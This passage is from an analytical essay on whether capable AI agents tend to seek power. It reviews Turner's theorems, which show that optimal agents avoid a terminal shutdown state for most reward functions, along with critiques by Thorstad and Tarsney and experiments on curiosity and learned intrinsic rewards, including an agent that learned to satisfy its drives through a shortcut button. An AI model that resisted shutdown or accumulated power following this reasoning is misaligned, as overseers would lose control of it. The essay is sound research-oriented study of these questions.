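In the maze, if any reward function makes the left room strictly the best, swapping that room's reward with the reward of the first room on the right makes the right door the better choice. The swap turns different left-favouring functions into different right-favouring ones, so there are at least as many right-favouring functions as left-favouring ones. In the theorems, "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour the first action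 as favour the second.

If the four rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left door is best in 6 of the 24 possible arrangements and the right door in 18. One swap guarantees only that the right door is best in at least as many arrangements as the left. The three possible swaps here, one for each room on the right, produce the ratio of three to one. Turner and colleagues leave open whether more swaps always mean a stronger tendency.

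The general theorem compares visit distributions instead of rooms. A visit distribution records how often, with discounting, the agent will be in each state under a given policy. One action is optimal for most reward functions if it and the alternative lead to separate parts of the environment, and the visit distributions available after it include a relabelled copy of those available after the alternative. This condition is demanding because the copy must be exact. A second theorem, for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, compares only the patterns in which an agent can settle permanently, and it applies to many more environments.

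The main application of these theorems is shutdown, which designers often represent as a terminal state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in any of several other states, avoiding shutdown is best for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, keeping the rules but discarding the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so for most reward functions over the game's states, it is best not to die immediately.

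This works only if the agent is patient. If the passage and the hall had rewards of their own, a mouse that cared only about its next step would choose each door equally often. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

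### Counting reward functions and training agents

The count treats every arrangement of rewards equally, but a training process may favour some over others. If an experimenter always puts the food in the left room, every well-trained mouse will go left, even though the right-hand door is the better choice in 18 of the 24 arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers try to choose good ones.

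The philosopher David Thorstad makes this a central objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), where he considers two readings of "most". If it is meant to predict what one particular agent will do, the count is irrelevant, because the agent maximises its own reward regardless of what it would have wanted under a different arrangement. If it is a claim about agents that might easily have existed instead, the count matters only if a modest change in design or training would have rearranged the agent's values.

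Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would describe a man who mildly enjoys robbery and thinks helping is terrible. Thorstad doubts that a different upbringing could easily have made him that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the values so that they favour crime, but hardly increases the chance that he would have become a criminal.

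This is a sound objection to treating the count as a forecast. A statistical claim about goals requires knowing the distribution of goals that training produces, and the theorems don't model training. But the counting argument is stronger when one agent receives many different tasks. If the experimenter hides food in a randomly chosen room each day, a competent mouse goes right on about three days in four, whatever its upbringing. Suppose instead that the mouse has to choose a door before it learns the day's rewards. With uniformly distributed rewards, it expects 3/4 per step from the hall and 1/2 from the passage, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1/4 per step to take the right door. It would do this without any built-in drive, because it does not yet know what it will need.

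An agent's learned goal may also differ from its reward function. In a follow-up paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, and that most settings would therefore produce policies that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond their formal results and needs its own argument. An agent rewarded with food might come to value food, the smell of food or the right-hand door, and we cannot determine which by counting reward functions.

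The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can get from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it cannot leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could avoid the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent might regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then it is unclear why shutdown should count for less because it is only one state.

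The second answer seems more plausible. Suppose the left room of the maze has ten corners where the mouse could settle. If each corner has an independent reward, the left door offers ten chances of the best reward, and the right door is best only 3 times in 13. If all the corners have the same reward, the right door is again best three times in four. The number of options a place offers therefore depends on which differences matter to the agent's goals.

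The restriction to optimal policies also matters, because a limited agent may keep different options open than an optimal one would. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with an astronomically large number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half the actions then lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An optimal agent can choose from two end states on the left and three on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the third or fourth, so in practice it has two options on the left and one on the right.

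If the end states have independent, identically distributed rewards and the agent cares about the long run, the optimal agent goes right three times in five, while the limited agent goes left two times in three. Each agent more often picks the direction that it understands to keep more options open. An observer who knew only the true map would think the limited agent was giving up options.

### Useful power and pursued power

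In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues that certain things would help with many final goals, and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that the first can be true without the second. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

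This gap appears when someone applies the theorems to an agent whose other values are unknown. Going right may be useful for most of the goals an agent could have in the maze, but an agent that dislikes what it must do to get through the door may still go left. The theorems themselves have no such gap, because the reward function is supposed to contain everything the agent cares about. A mouse that hated the hall would have a low reward for the hall, and its optimal policy would account for that.

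Much of Thorstad's criticism concerns the stronger claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A correlation between capability and option-seeking requires much less. Thorstad also cites an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that is sceptical about power in general. Gallow finds that very weak assumptions about an agent's designers support convergence on only a few aims, including keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

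Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly defends the claim that they will. It models choices as decision trees with uncertain outcomes, and represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance. If one choice leaves the agent all the options that another would, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If that choice also expands what the agent can bring about in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and may do so even at a small risk of a bad outcome.

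Free information works similarly. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can still act as if it hadn't learned it, so its set of possible strategies cannot shrink. Suppose food is in one of two rooms with equal probability. A mouse that has to guess gets half a meal on average, while a mouse that can look first always gets a whole one, so it should be willing to give up to half a meal for a look. Once it knows where the food is, it gains nothing by looking again and stops, whereas a mouse that likes looking for its own sake might continue.

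Real choices usually open some options and close others, which limits how much the argument can predict. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible prizes, and an agent can either strike out one and receive one of the other three at random, or raise one prize's chance to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. Let a prize be worth 1 to an agent that likes it and 0 to one that doesn't. An agent that likes every prize except one expects 1 from the first offer and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes only one prize expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so neither offer gives more power to agents in general.

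Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little to give up. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence would be a better guide to how agents behave when they have a good chance of such power than when they have many rivals. With many rivals, Tarsney argues, seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life.

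An agent might also object to power-seeking itself. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's values, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the average tendency to seek power may remain. But he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random. Developers may know a lot about those goals, and could train a system to dislike gaining power.

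### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a curiosity bonus to the task reward changes the reward function, and may change the best policy too. Suppose a mouse is two doors away from food worth 3 points, eating ends the trial, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To speed up learning, the experimenter adds 1 point for every step towards the food. Going straight there earns 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6. But stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, so the best policy is now never to eat.

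Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The experimenter chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and pays

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. The discounted sum of these payments along any path is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. With a bounded potential and γ below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in s₀ receives this constant, so the ranking of the policies does not change and the optimal policy stays optimal.

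For the hungry mouse, let Φ be minus the number of doors between it and the food. The bonus is now 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 for the first step forward, 1 for the second, and −0.8 for a step back from one door away to two. Going straight to the food earns 1.1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.7, and going back and forth forever earns 2. Without any bonus, the two plans would earn 2.7 and 0, so the bonus adds exactly 2 to each.

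Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus that lacks this form may make a worse policy optimal. They traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping, the practice of adding guiding rewards, to such bonuses.

A potential-based bonus can help an agent learn faster without giving it a new goal. Many learning algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but whose initial Q-values include the potential. The experimenter could therefore drop the bonus and start the mouse with better estimates.

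The usual curiosity bonuses do not have this form. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus adds up to zero around any path that returns to its starting point, because the mouse loses on some steps what it gains on others. A bonus of 1/√n for the n-th visit to a room is always positive, so its total around every loop is positive. It also depends on the mouse's history, not just the room it is in. Rewards for surprise or learning progress depend on what the agent's model has already learned, so they too are not differences in a fixed potential.

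In a single small maze, the visit bonus fades, so the best policy for the combined reward approaches the best policy for the task. But if the experimenter keeps adding rooms, the bonus can keep distracting the mouse from its food.

An ordinary empowerment bonus, which rewards the agent at every step for how much control its current state offers, need not fade. Suppose one room provides food worth 1 point per step, and another has no food but has four working levers, which give 2 bits of empowerment. If the experimenter gives β points per bit and β is above 0.5, the best policy is to stay among the levers forever. Rewarding *changes* in empowerment instead, with Φ equal to β times empowerment, would remove this effect. At γ = 0.9, a mouse coming from a room without control would receive 1.8β on entering the lever room. It would then lose 0.2β for each step it stayed there, and if it never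 left, the discounted total of those losses would also be 1.8β. The bonus would still guide an inexperienced mouse towards the levers, but would no longer make it worth staying there just for the empowerment.

So a designer who selects bonuses only because they speed up learning could end up with potential-based ones, which don't change the best policy. A trained agent may still fail to reach that policy or may learn an objective that its reward did not specify.

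### Does a universal agent maximise empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the bolder claim that a universal agent seeks power both as a means to reward and as a direct result of an intrinsic drive to maximise empowerment. If they were right, something like a drive would come with the highest levels of capability. Their argument is purely theoretical and is about AIXI, the uncomputable optimal agent, and Self-AIXI, a learning agent that approximates AIXI by predicting its own actions.

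The derivation starts from the mutual information that empowerment maximises, which for an action a and a later observation s can also be written as

I = E[log p(a|s) − log p(a)]

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the agent took action a, given that s followed. This is hard to compute in a large environment, so researchers substitute a learned guess, q(a|s). Variational empowerment is the highest value of E[log q(a|s) − log p(a)] over the available guesses. Adding and subtracting log p(a|s) gives

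E[log q(a|s) − log p(a)] = I − E[log p(a|s) − log q(a|s)] = I − D(p‖q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the true distribution. It is never negative and is zero when the two are equal, so the variational estimate of I can be too low but never too high.

Hayashi and Takahashi then identify p(a|s) with the optimal policy π* and q(a|s) with ζ, Self-AIXI's current mixture of policies. For a sequence of actions they add up the divergences at each step, which gives

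variational empowerment = I − Σ D(π*‖ζ)

As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence shrinks to zero, so the right-hand side rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent maximises its empowerment by improving its policy.

But closing the gap improves the estimate of I without increasing I. Suppose a mouse is in a room with four working levers, so that I can be as high as 2 bits, and its guess starts with a divergence of 0.5 bits. As the guess improves, the estimate rises from 1.5 bits to 2, but the mouse still has the same four levers. For a second mouse, in a room where the levers do nothing, I is zero, and the same improvement raises the estimate from −0.5 bits to 0. Both mice have maximised the estimate for the room they are in, but this gives neither a reason to prefer the room with more control.

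It is also doubtful that the two distributions are the same. The derivation uses policies both to infer from an outcome which lever the mouse pulled and to choose which lever to pull next, but these are different tasks. Empowerment also takes a maximum over all possible ways of choosing actions, whereas here the optimal policy has already fixed the choice. If that policy always pulls the red lever, the action is certain, so the mutual information for that step is zero even though all four levers work.

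The divergence does not last either. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to Self-AIXI's objective, proportional to the divergence and weighted by λ, and state that the penalty goes to zero as learning continues. They explain in the appendix that once the learner's policy ζ equals the optimal policy π*, the penalty disappears and the agent makes the same choice as the optimal policy. (The appendix gives λ both a positive and a negative sign. With a positive sign, the rule as written rewards actions that the optimal policy favours *less* than the learner does.) At most, then, the penalty would help train an inexperienced learner by pulling it towards the policy that earns the most reward.

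Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate the supposed drive with a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They say an agent interested only in external reward might be indifferent, whereas an empowerment-seeking agent would choose the region with many actions. But AIXI plans ahead, so it would also choose that region if the extra control could bring more reward later. If the long-run reward were also the same, AIXI would be indifferent, and so would Self-AIXI once it had converged. An agent with a separate goal of empowerment would still choose the region with more control, and would give up some reward to get there.

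## Experiments that search for the reward that makes an agent succeed

A limited agent may benefit from a reward that would only distract an optimal one. To find such rewards, researchers have given copies of the same learner many different rewards and kept the reward whose learner did best on a separate measure of success. If the rewards they keep encourage novelty or control, selecting agents for success can favour those with such drives.

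Sorg's doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), illustrates the idea with chess. A designer wants a program that wins as often as possible, but rewarding only wins gives the program very little to learn from. Rewarding it for capturing the opponent's queen as well might help, even though the designer doesn't care about queens. Yudkowsky's observation that the best chess programs will give up a queen to win is compatible with this, because those programs look far enough ahead not to need the extra reward.

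### Fitness and reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), define the optimal reward for a given learner as

optimal reward = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

R is the set of rewards under consideration, h is everything that happens in the life of a learner that uses reward r, and F is the learner's fitness, such as the number of meals it eats. E is the average over many lives in a range of environments. The learner never receives F. It tries to get as much r as it can, and the experimenter counts the meals that result. R always includes the fitness-based reward, which rewards only meals, so the optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based one. The experiments can show how much better the optimal reward does and what it rewards.

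In the first of Singh and colleagues' two experiments, the learner lived on a grid of 36 squares, with boxes in two of the four corners. The choice of corners varied between lives but stayed fixed within each one. A closed box could contain food. When the learner opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, during which the learner could eat, and then the food escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. They tried 54,000 rewards, each of which assigned points according to the state of the boxes and whether the learner was hungry. In one version of the experiment, the learner lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life.

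The best reward beat the best fitness-based one in both versions. It rewarded eating but also favored half-open boxes. In the version with the empty boxes, a hungry learner lost 0.05 points at each step, or only 0.01 if a box was half-open. Learners with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, much as an animal plays, and already knew the environment when the food arrived. They then ran back and forth between the two boxes, while learners with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other rewards kept both boxes open for even longer, but their learners spent less time eating.

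An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers suggests how finely such a drive needs tuning. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) describe a world where only eating counts towards fitness, but a thirsty learner cannot eat. They tried 3,240 rewards, and all those that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 points per step, and only a narrow range around it gave any advantage. Learners with a stronger dislike of thirst stayed well watered but ate less. This is a small working model of Land's idea that ends are overgrown means, but here making the drive slightly too strong removed the benefit.

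The other experiment in the 2010 paper comes closer to curiosity. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors, and a worm waits at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches the same square. It learns a model of its world and plans with that model, but the model takes no account of where the bird has already looked. Its reward at each step is

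r = β_F · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action from one step ago therefore earns no recency reward, and repeating one from ten steps ago earns 0.9β_c.

The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency, so the bird received about 0.89 points for a move it had not made for ten steps and 0.147 for a worm. It ate 408.7 worms on average in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5, and a bird rewarded only for eating worms ate 1.1. The last bird got stuck because its model led it to expect food where it had eaten before.

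A potential-based bonus, which leaves the best policy unchanged, could not have helped this bird. Under its faulty model, the best plan for getting worms kept it stuck, so a useful reward had to change its plans permanently. Singh and colleagues point out that such bonuses have limited use whenever an agent cannot reach the best policy, either because its life is too short or because its model is wrong.

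The researchers who ran these experiments conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but no animal is rewarded for that directly. Sex is more closely tied to it than childhood play, but both are only predictors of it. Rewards therefore lie on a continuum, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success. On this view, hunger is as much a built-in drive as curiosity, so it is not surprising that selection favours drives of some kind. The argument about option-seeking depends on selection favouring drives at the least direct end of the continuum, for things that help with almost any task.

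Singh and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Evolved desires for food and sex are useful only because animals lack that understanding.

### How the benefit depends on the agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea by varying how many steps ahead the bird looked when choosing each action. They used the same three corridors but let the bird see the worm from anywhere. The longest trip to a meal takes eight steps. If a bird can look only three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, every plan it considers yields no reward, so it moves at random. Adding a reward for actions it has not taken recently makes it search the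 corridors systematically until a worm comes within its planning range.

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination of the two rewards and compared it with a reward for worms alone. At depth 0, the bird does not plan and acts randomly whatever its reward. At depth 8 and above, a reward for worms alone already leads to optimal behaviour, so the recency reward cannot improve it. At the depths in between, adding the recency reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as letting the bird plan two steps further.

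In their second experiment, the worm was again invisible from a distance, and the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but still had the faulty model. Sorg and colleagues compared it with an unbounded agent that kept track of which corridors it had checked since its last meal. The average numbers of worms per step were:

- 0.1153 for the unbounded agent
- 0.0745 for the bird with the best internal reward
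- 0.0060 for a bird that moved at random
- 0.0000086 for the bird with a reward for worms alone.

Over the 200,000 steps of each trial, that comes to about 23,000 worms for the unbounded agent, 14,900 for the bird with the best internal reward, 1,200 for the random bird, and fewer than two for the bird rewarded only for worms. The drive greatly helped an agent that could not remember where it had looked. But the unbounded agent, which had no such drive, ate about 55% more than the bird with the best one. It searched the corridors as a means of getting worms, and searched more efficiently because it knew which ones it had ruled out.

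In the third experiment, a different limitation favoured nearly the opposite drive. The bird could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room in the middle of its world. Rewarded only for eating worms, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other. The best reward gave a weight of 0.267 to eating, 0.047 to actions the bird had rarely tried, and −0.963 to situations its model predicted badly. A bird with this reward took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. Sorg's dissertation compares a penalty for badly predicted situations to anxiety.

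In a fourth experiment, a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm, an effect the bird's model also failed to capture. The reward from the dark room worked well there too. With it, the bird got 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 with a reward for worms alone. So the aversion was fairly general, since it carried over to a new world with a different problem. But it made the bird avoid part of its world, which is hard to describe as option-seeking.

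Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unbounded agents gain nothing from goals that differ from their designer's. Their sentence names a different pair of agents, but their reason fits this comparison. They call the choice of agents unbounded when it includes every possible way of getting from an agent's history to its next action. Those possibilities already include the best behaviour, so changing the agent's goals can't improve on it, and the conjecture is close to true by definition. More substantially, they suggest that the benefit of an internal reward peaks at some intermediate level of limitation, and that this may hold for other kinds of limits and environments.

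If so, the correlation between drives and capability depends on which agents one compares, and selection can reverse it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a population of birds have planning depth 4 and half have depth 8. At depth 4, birds eat 9 worms per 100 steps with the recency drive and 5 without it. At depth 8, they eat 15 either way, because the drive is too weak to divert them. If half the birds at each depth have the drive, those with it eat 12 worms on average and those without it 10, a correlation of about 0.24. A breeder now keeps only the more successful kind of bird at each depth. All the depth-4 birds then have the drive, while the depth-8 birds are still evenly split. The drive is now more common, but birds with it eat 11 worms on average and those without it 15, a correlation of about −0.58.

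In a population of depth-0 and depth-4 birds, the same breeding would produce a positive correlation between the drive and capability. Half of the depth-0 birds would still have the drive, since it makes no difference to them, while all of the more capable depth-4 birds would have it. Across the full range of planning depths, the drive would therefore become more common with capability at first and then less common.

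This experiment varied the bird's planning and kept the task the same. Eight steps of planning are enough for three corridors, but no real agent is unbounded in the wider world, and more capable agents usually take on harder tasks. If tasks get harder as fast as agents improve, the agents may stay at the intermediate stage, where drives help most. Lumpenspace could make this argument about a long contest for control of the future, in which the rivals also keep improving. Whether the correlation eventually falls depends on how capable an agent is relative to the demands of its environment.

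### Rewards learned by evolution and by gradient

Testing thousands of rewards one at a time works only in very small worlds. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead evolved rewards as short computer programs in the world with food and water. The evolved rewards did better than the best one from the exhaustive search. Adding two or four inputs of pure noise slowed evolution only slightly, so evolution seems to have filtered them out. These were early results in one small world, but they suggest that selection can identify which features of a task matter.

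Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, made the search much faster by using calculus. Their agent has one neural network for its policy, with parameters θ, and another for its internal reward, with parameters η. The learning algorithm first adjusts the policy to earn more of the task reward and the internal reward combined, which changes θ to θ′. It then adjusts the internal reward to raise the task reward alone, J, using the chain rule:

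∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J · ∇_η θ′

The last factor is the effect of the internal reward on the new policy, and the one before it is the effect of the new policy on the task score. The product therefore shows how to change the internal reward so that an agent trained on it does better at the task.

In tests on 15 Atari video games, the method did better than task reward alone in every game, and by more than 10% of the human score in nine. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because the plotted results use the best settings found for the new method but standard settings for the agent trained on task reward alone. In tests on simulated robots that received their task reward only once every 20 steps, the learned reward improved performance in four out of five cases and worsened it in the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant.

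Zheng and colleagues also trained the robots' policies on the learned reward alone. The robots did about as well as with both rewards in three of the five cases, better in one and worse in one. The learned reward must therefore have captured much of the task. It was also available at every step, so it could have helped just by immediately rewarding movements that the task reward would reward later. Such a reward would give the robot the goal of doing its task, without any general drive.

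Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a setup in which curiosity was more likely to emerge. They trained one internal reward over many lives, each with a new agent that started with random behaviour and learned from that reward. The reward could depend on the agent's whole history in that life. In one world, the agent had 200 attempts per life to find an invisible goal, whose position changed only between lives. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to stop exploring and go straight back to it. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept drawing the agent away from the goal even after it had found it.

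So selection for task success alone can produce curiosity, but in this case the curiosity stopped once the agent found the goal. An agent trained on the learned reward would have behaved like the mouse that explores only to find food, because the reward reflected that each life contained only one goal.

In another world, the agent could choose among three objects. One might be very good or very bad, one was never good, and one was never bad. The learned reward encouraged the agent to try the first and third objects, discouraged it from touching the second, and then encouraged it to return to whichever had turned out better. When two of the objects swapped values every 250 attempts, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current favourite a few attempts before each swap, which made the agent less committed to one choice and quicker to adapt. Of all these searches, this one came closest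 to rewarding an agent for keeping its options open, and the reward appeared just before the agent needed those options.

The reward these agents received carried information from earlier lives, which gave them an advantage over agents trained on task reward or ordinary curiosity bonuses. Zheng and colleagues therefore also tested RL², a method that stores what it learns from earlier lives in the policy itself and trains on task reward. RL² did better than the learned internal reward in the original worlds. But when the experimenters reversed the agent's controls, swapping left with right and up with down, RL² did badly, while new agents could still learn from the internal reward. That reward was given for reaching places and objects, however the agent moved. It also worked for agents that could move diagonally as well and for agents with a different learning algorithm.

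Selection can thus store the same experience either as drives or as skills. An agent can use inherited skills immediately, but one that inherits only drives must learn its skills from the beginning. On this evidence, drives are more useful than skills when bodies or learning methods change but the same things remain worth pursuing.

### A searched drive on a new task

If a winning reward expresses a general drive, it should also help with tasks that played no part in the search. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a preprint, tested this and published the planned comparisons before running the search. The agents live in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each has four needs: to see new views, to pick things up, to drop them, and to open or close things. A need has a level h between 0 and 1 and starts each episode at 0.5. The matching event lowers it, and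 it may then grow back. The internal reward is the fall in

V = Σ w_k · h_k²

where w_k is the weight of need k. For each need, the search had to choose the weight, how much an event relieves the need, and how fast it grows back, which makes twelve numbers in all.

An evolutionary algorithm tried 120 combinations on two training tasks, and a random search tried another 120. The combination selected from the evolutionary search rewards the first pickup, the first drop and the first opening or closing in each episode. The first drop, for example, lowers the corresponding need from 0.5 to 0 and earns 0.966 × 0.5², or about 0.24 points. Only the need for new views grows back.

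Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each reward on each task. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, so they reflect how quickly agents learned as well as how well they did in the end. The new task was to fetch a key from a side room and use it to open a locked door in front of the target.

| Reward | New task | Training task: DoorKey | Training task: UnlockPickup |
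|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from evolutionary search | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Selected from random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Task reward alone | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Task reward plus novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

On the new task, the evolved reward clearly beat task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the reward from random search, as Metoyer had predicted. But the hand-designed reward did better still. All 20 agents with it learned to solve the task reliably, compared with four of the 20 with the evolved reward. On this task, the hand-designed reward rewarded agents for exploring, for picking up only keys, and for opening only the door that was locked at the start. It also had needs that grew back, which may explain part of the difference between the two rewards. Metoyer planned no formal test of that difference.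 On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward rewarded any pickup and any opening, it did much worse than the evolved one.

Metoyer also added an action that sets all four needs to zero without a penalty. Taking it at the start of an episode immediately gives an agent with the evolved reward about 0.64 points, the most internal reward it can collect in an episode. Three of the four needs never grow back, so the agent then gets no internal reward for picking things up, dropping them or opening doors, and loses the guidance that made the reward useful. It could still earn the task reward, but few agents learned how. On DoorKey, the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

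Agents with task reward alone scored 0.286 on DoorKey, so a drive that had raised the average score by about 0.55 now lowered it by 0.15. Metoyer used different random seeds for the two groups and planned no formal test of this difference. In the selection model, adding one action would have reversed the sign of the gap between agents with and without the drive. Late in training, the agents used the button on only about 8% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. Lumpenspace expects drives to help with unknown unknowns, but here the unknown was an easy way to satisfy the drive, and the agents would probably have done better without the drive.

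### General drives or hints about the task

Many of the winning rewards are best understood as hints. A reward for half-open boxes helps because that is where the food is, and a penalty for thirst helps because thirsty learners can't eat. In a fifth experiment, by Sorg and colleagues, a two-jointed arm had to swing its tip above a line, and the best reward was based on the tip's height. Metoyer's evolved reward is more general, since the agent gets it for handling any object. But both training tasks and the new task involved picking up a key and opening a door. The plain novelty bonus, which is much closer to what people mean by curiosity, scored about a seventh as much on the new task.

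The foraging bird's recency reward is the best candidate for a general drive, because it does not refer to worms or corridors and would encourage exploration almost anywhere. But the search set its weight in a world where food never reappeared where the bird had just eaten. If the worms had always appeared in the same place, a bird that got 0.89 points for a neglected move and 0.147 for a meal would have kept leaving its food, and the search would presumably have produced a much smaller weight for recency.

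None of the studies gave the search an explicit measure of how many outcomes the agent could still bring about, such as empowerment, so they provide more evidence about novelty than about control. They show that selection for success can produce drives, sometimes with very large benefits for limited agents. They give much less support to the idea that these drives will be general. A better test would use many tasks with so little in common that a hint about one would be useless for most of the others. It would also give agents without drives the same experience from earlier lives, as Zheng and colleagues did with RL².

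The studies also don't show what the trained agents value, because they measure meals, game scores and completed tasks. The foraging bird consults its internal reward whenever it plans, so the experimenters built in its goal directly. In the box world, the reward instead trained the learners' habits. They might have come to value opening boxes for its own sake, or they might only have learned to do it. To find out, experimenters would need a test like the one with the permanent bowl of food, with the reward for opening boxes switched off.

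## Experiments comparing exploration bonuses with task reward alone

The searches produced rewards suited to a few small worlds. Designers of larger systems usually write one general curiosity bonus by hand. If they also train an agent on the task reward alone, with the same learning algorithm and amount of practice, the difference between the two agents' scores estimates the gap in success that the selection argument depends on. The gap is largest when an agent without the bonus would almost never come across the task reward. In other cases it is often small and sometimes negative.

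### Mazes and games with rare rewards

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for surprise. Each agent had a model that predicted a compressed description of what it would see next. The bonus was the model's squared error:

bonus = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is what the agent sees at step t, a_t is its action, f is the prediction, and φ compresses the next observation. The model keeps learning, so the agent soon gets almost no bonus for a familiar corridor.

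In one test, agents in a simulated nine-room maze earned a single point for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached the goal. Agents that also received an exploration bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on surprise alone, without the task reward, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The agents scored more points than a random player in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they compressed what they saw. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and losing brings back the original wall. The agent had already seen that wall many times, so restarting offered little surprise. It therefore learned to avoid losing and collected points as a by-product.

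Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games partly because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent can do worse than one that acts at random. Results from video games may therefore overstate how much curiosity would help with tasks that nobody designed to be interesting.

Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used two neural networks to measure novelty in a different way. The first has fixed random weights and converts each screen of the game into an arbitrary list of numbers, which is always the same for the same screen. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has visited, so its error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones. The agent receives this error as its bonus.

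They compared this bonus with the earlier surprise bonus and with task reward alone on six games where points are rare. Each agent trained on about two billion frames.

| Game | Random-network bonus | Surprise bonus | Task reward alone | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
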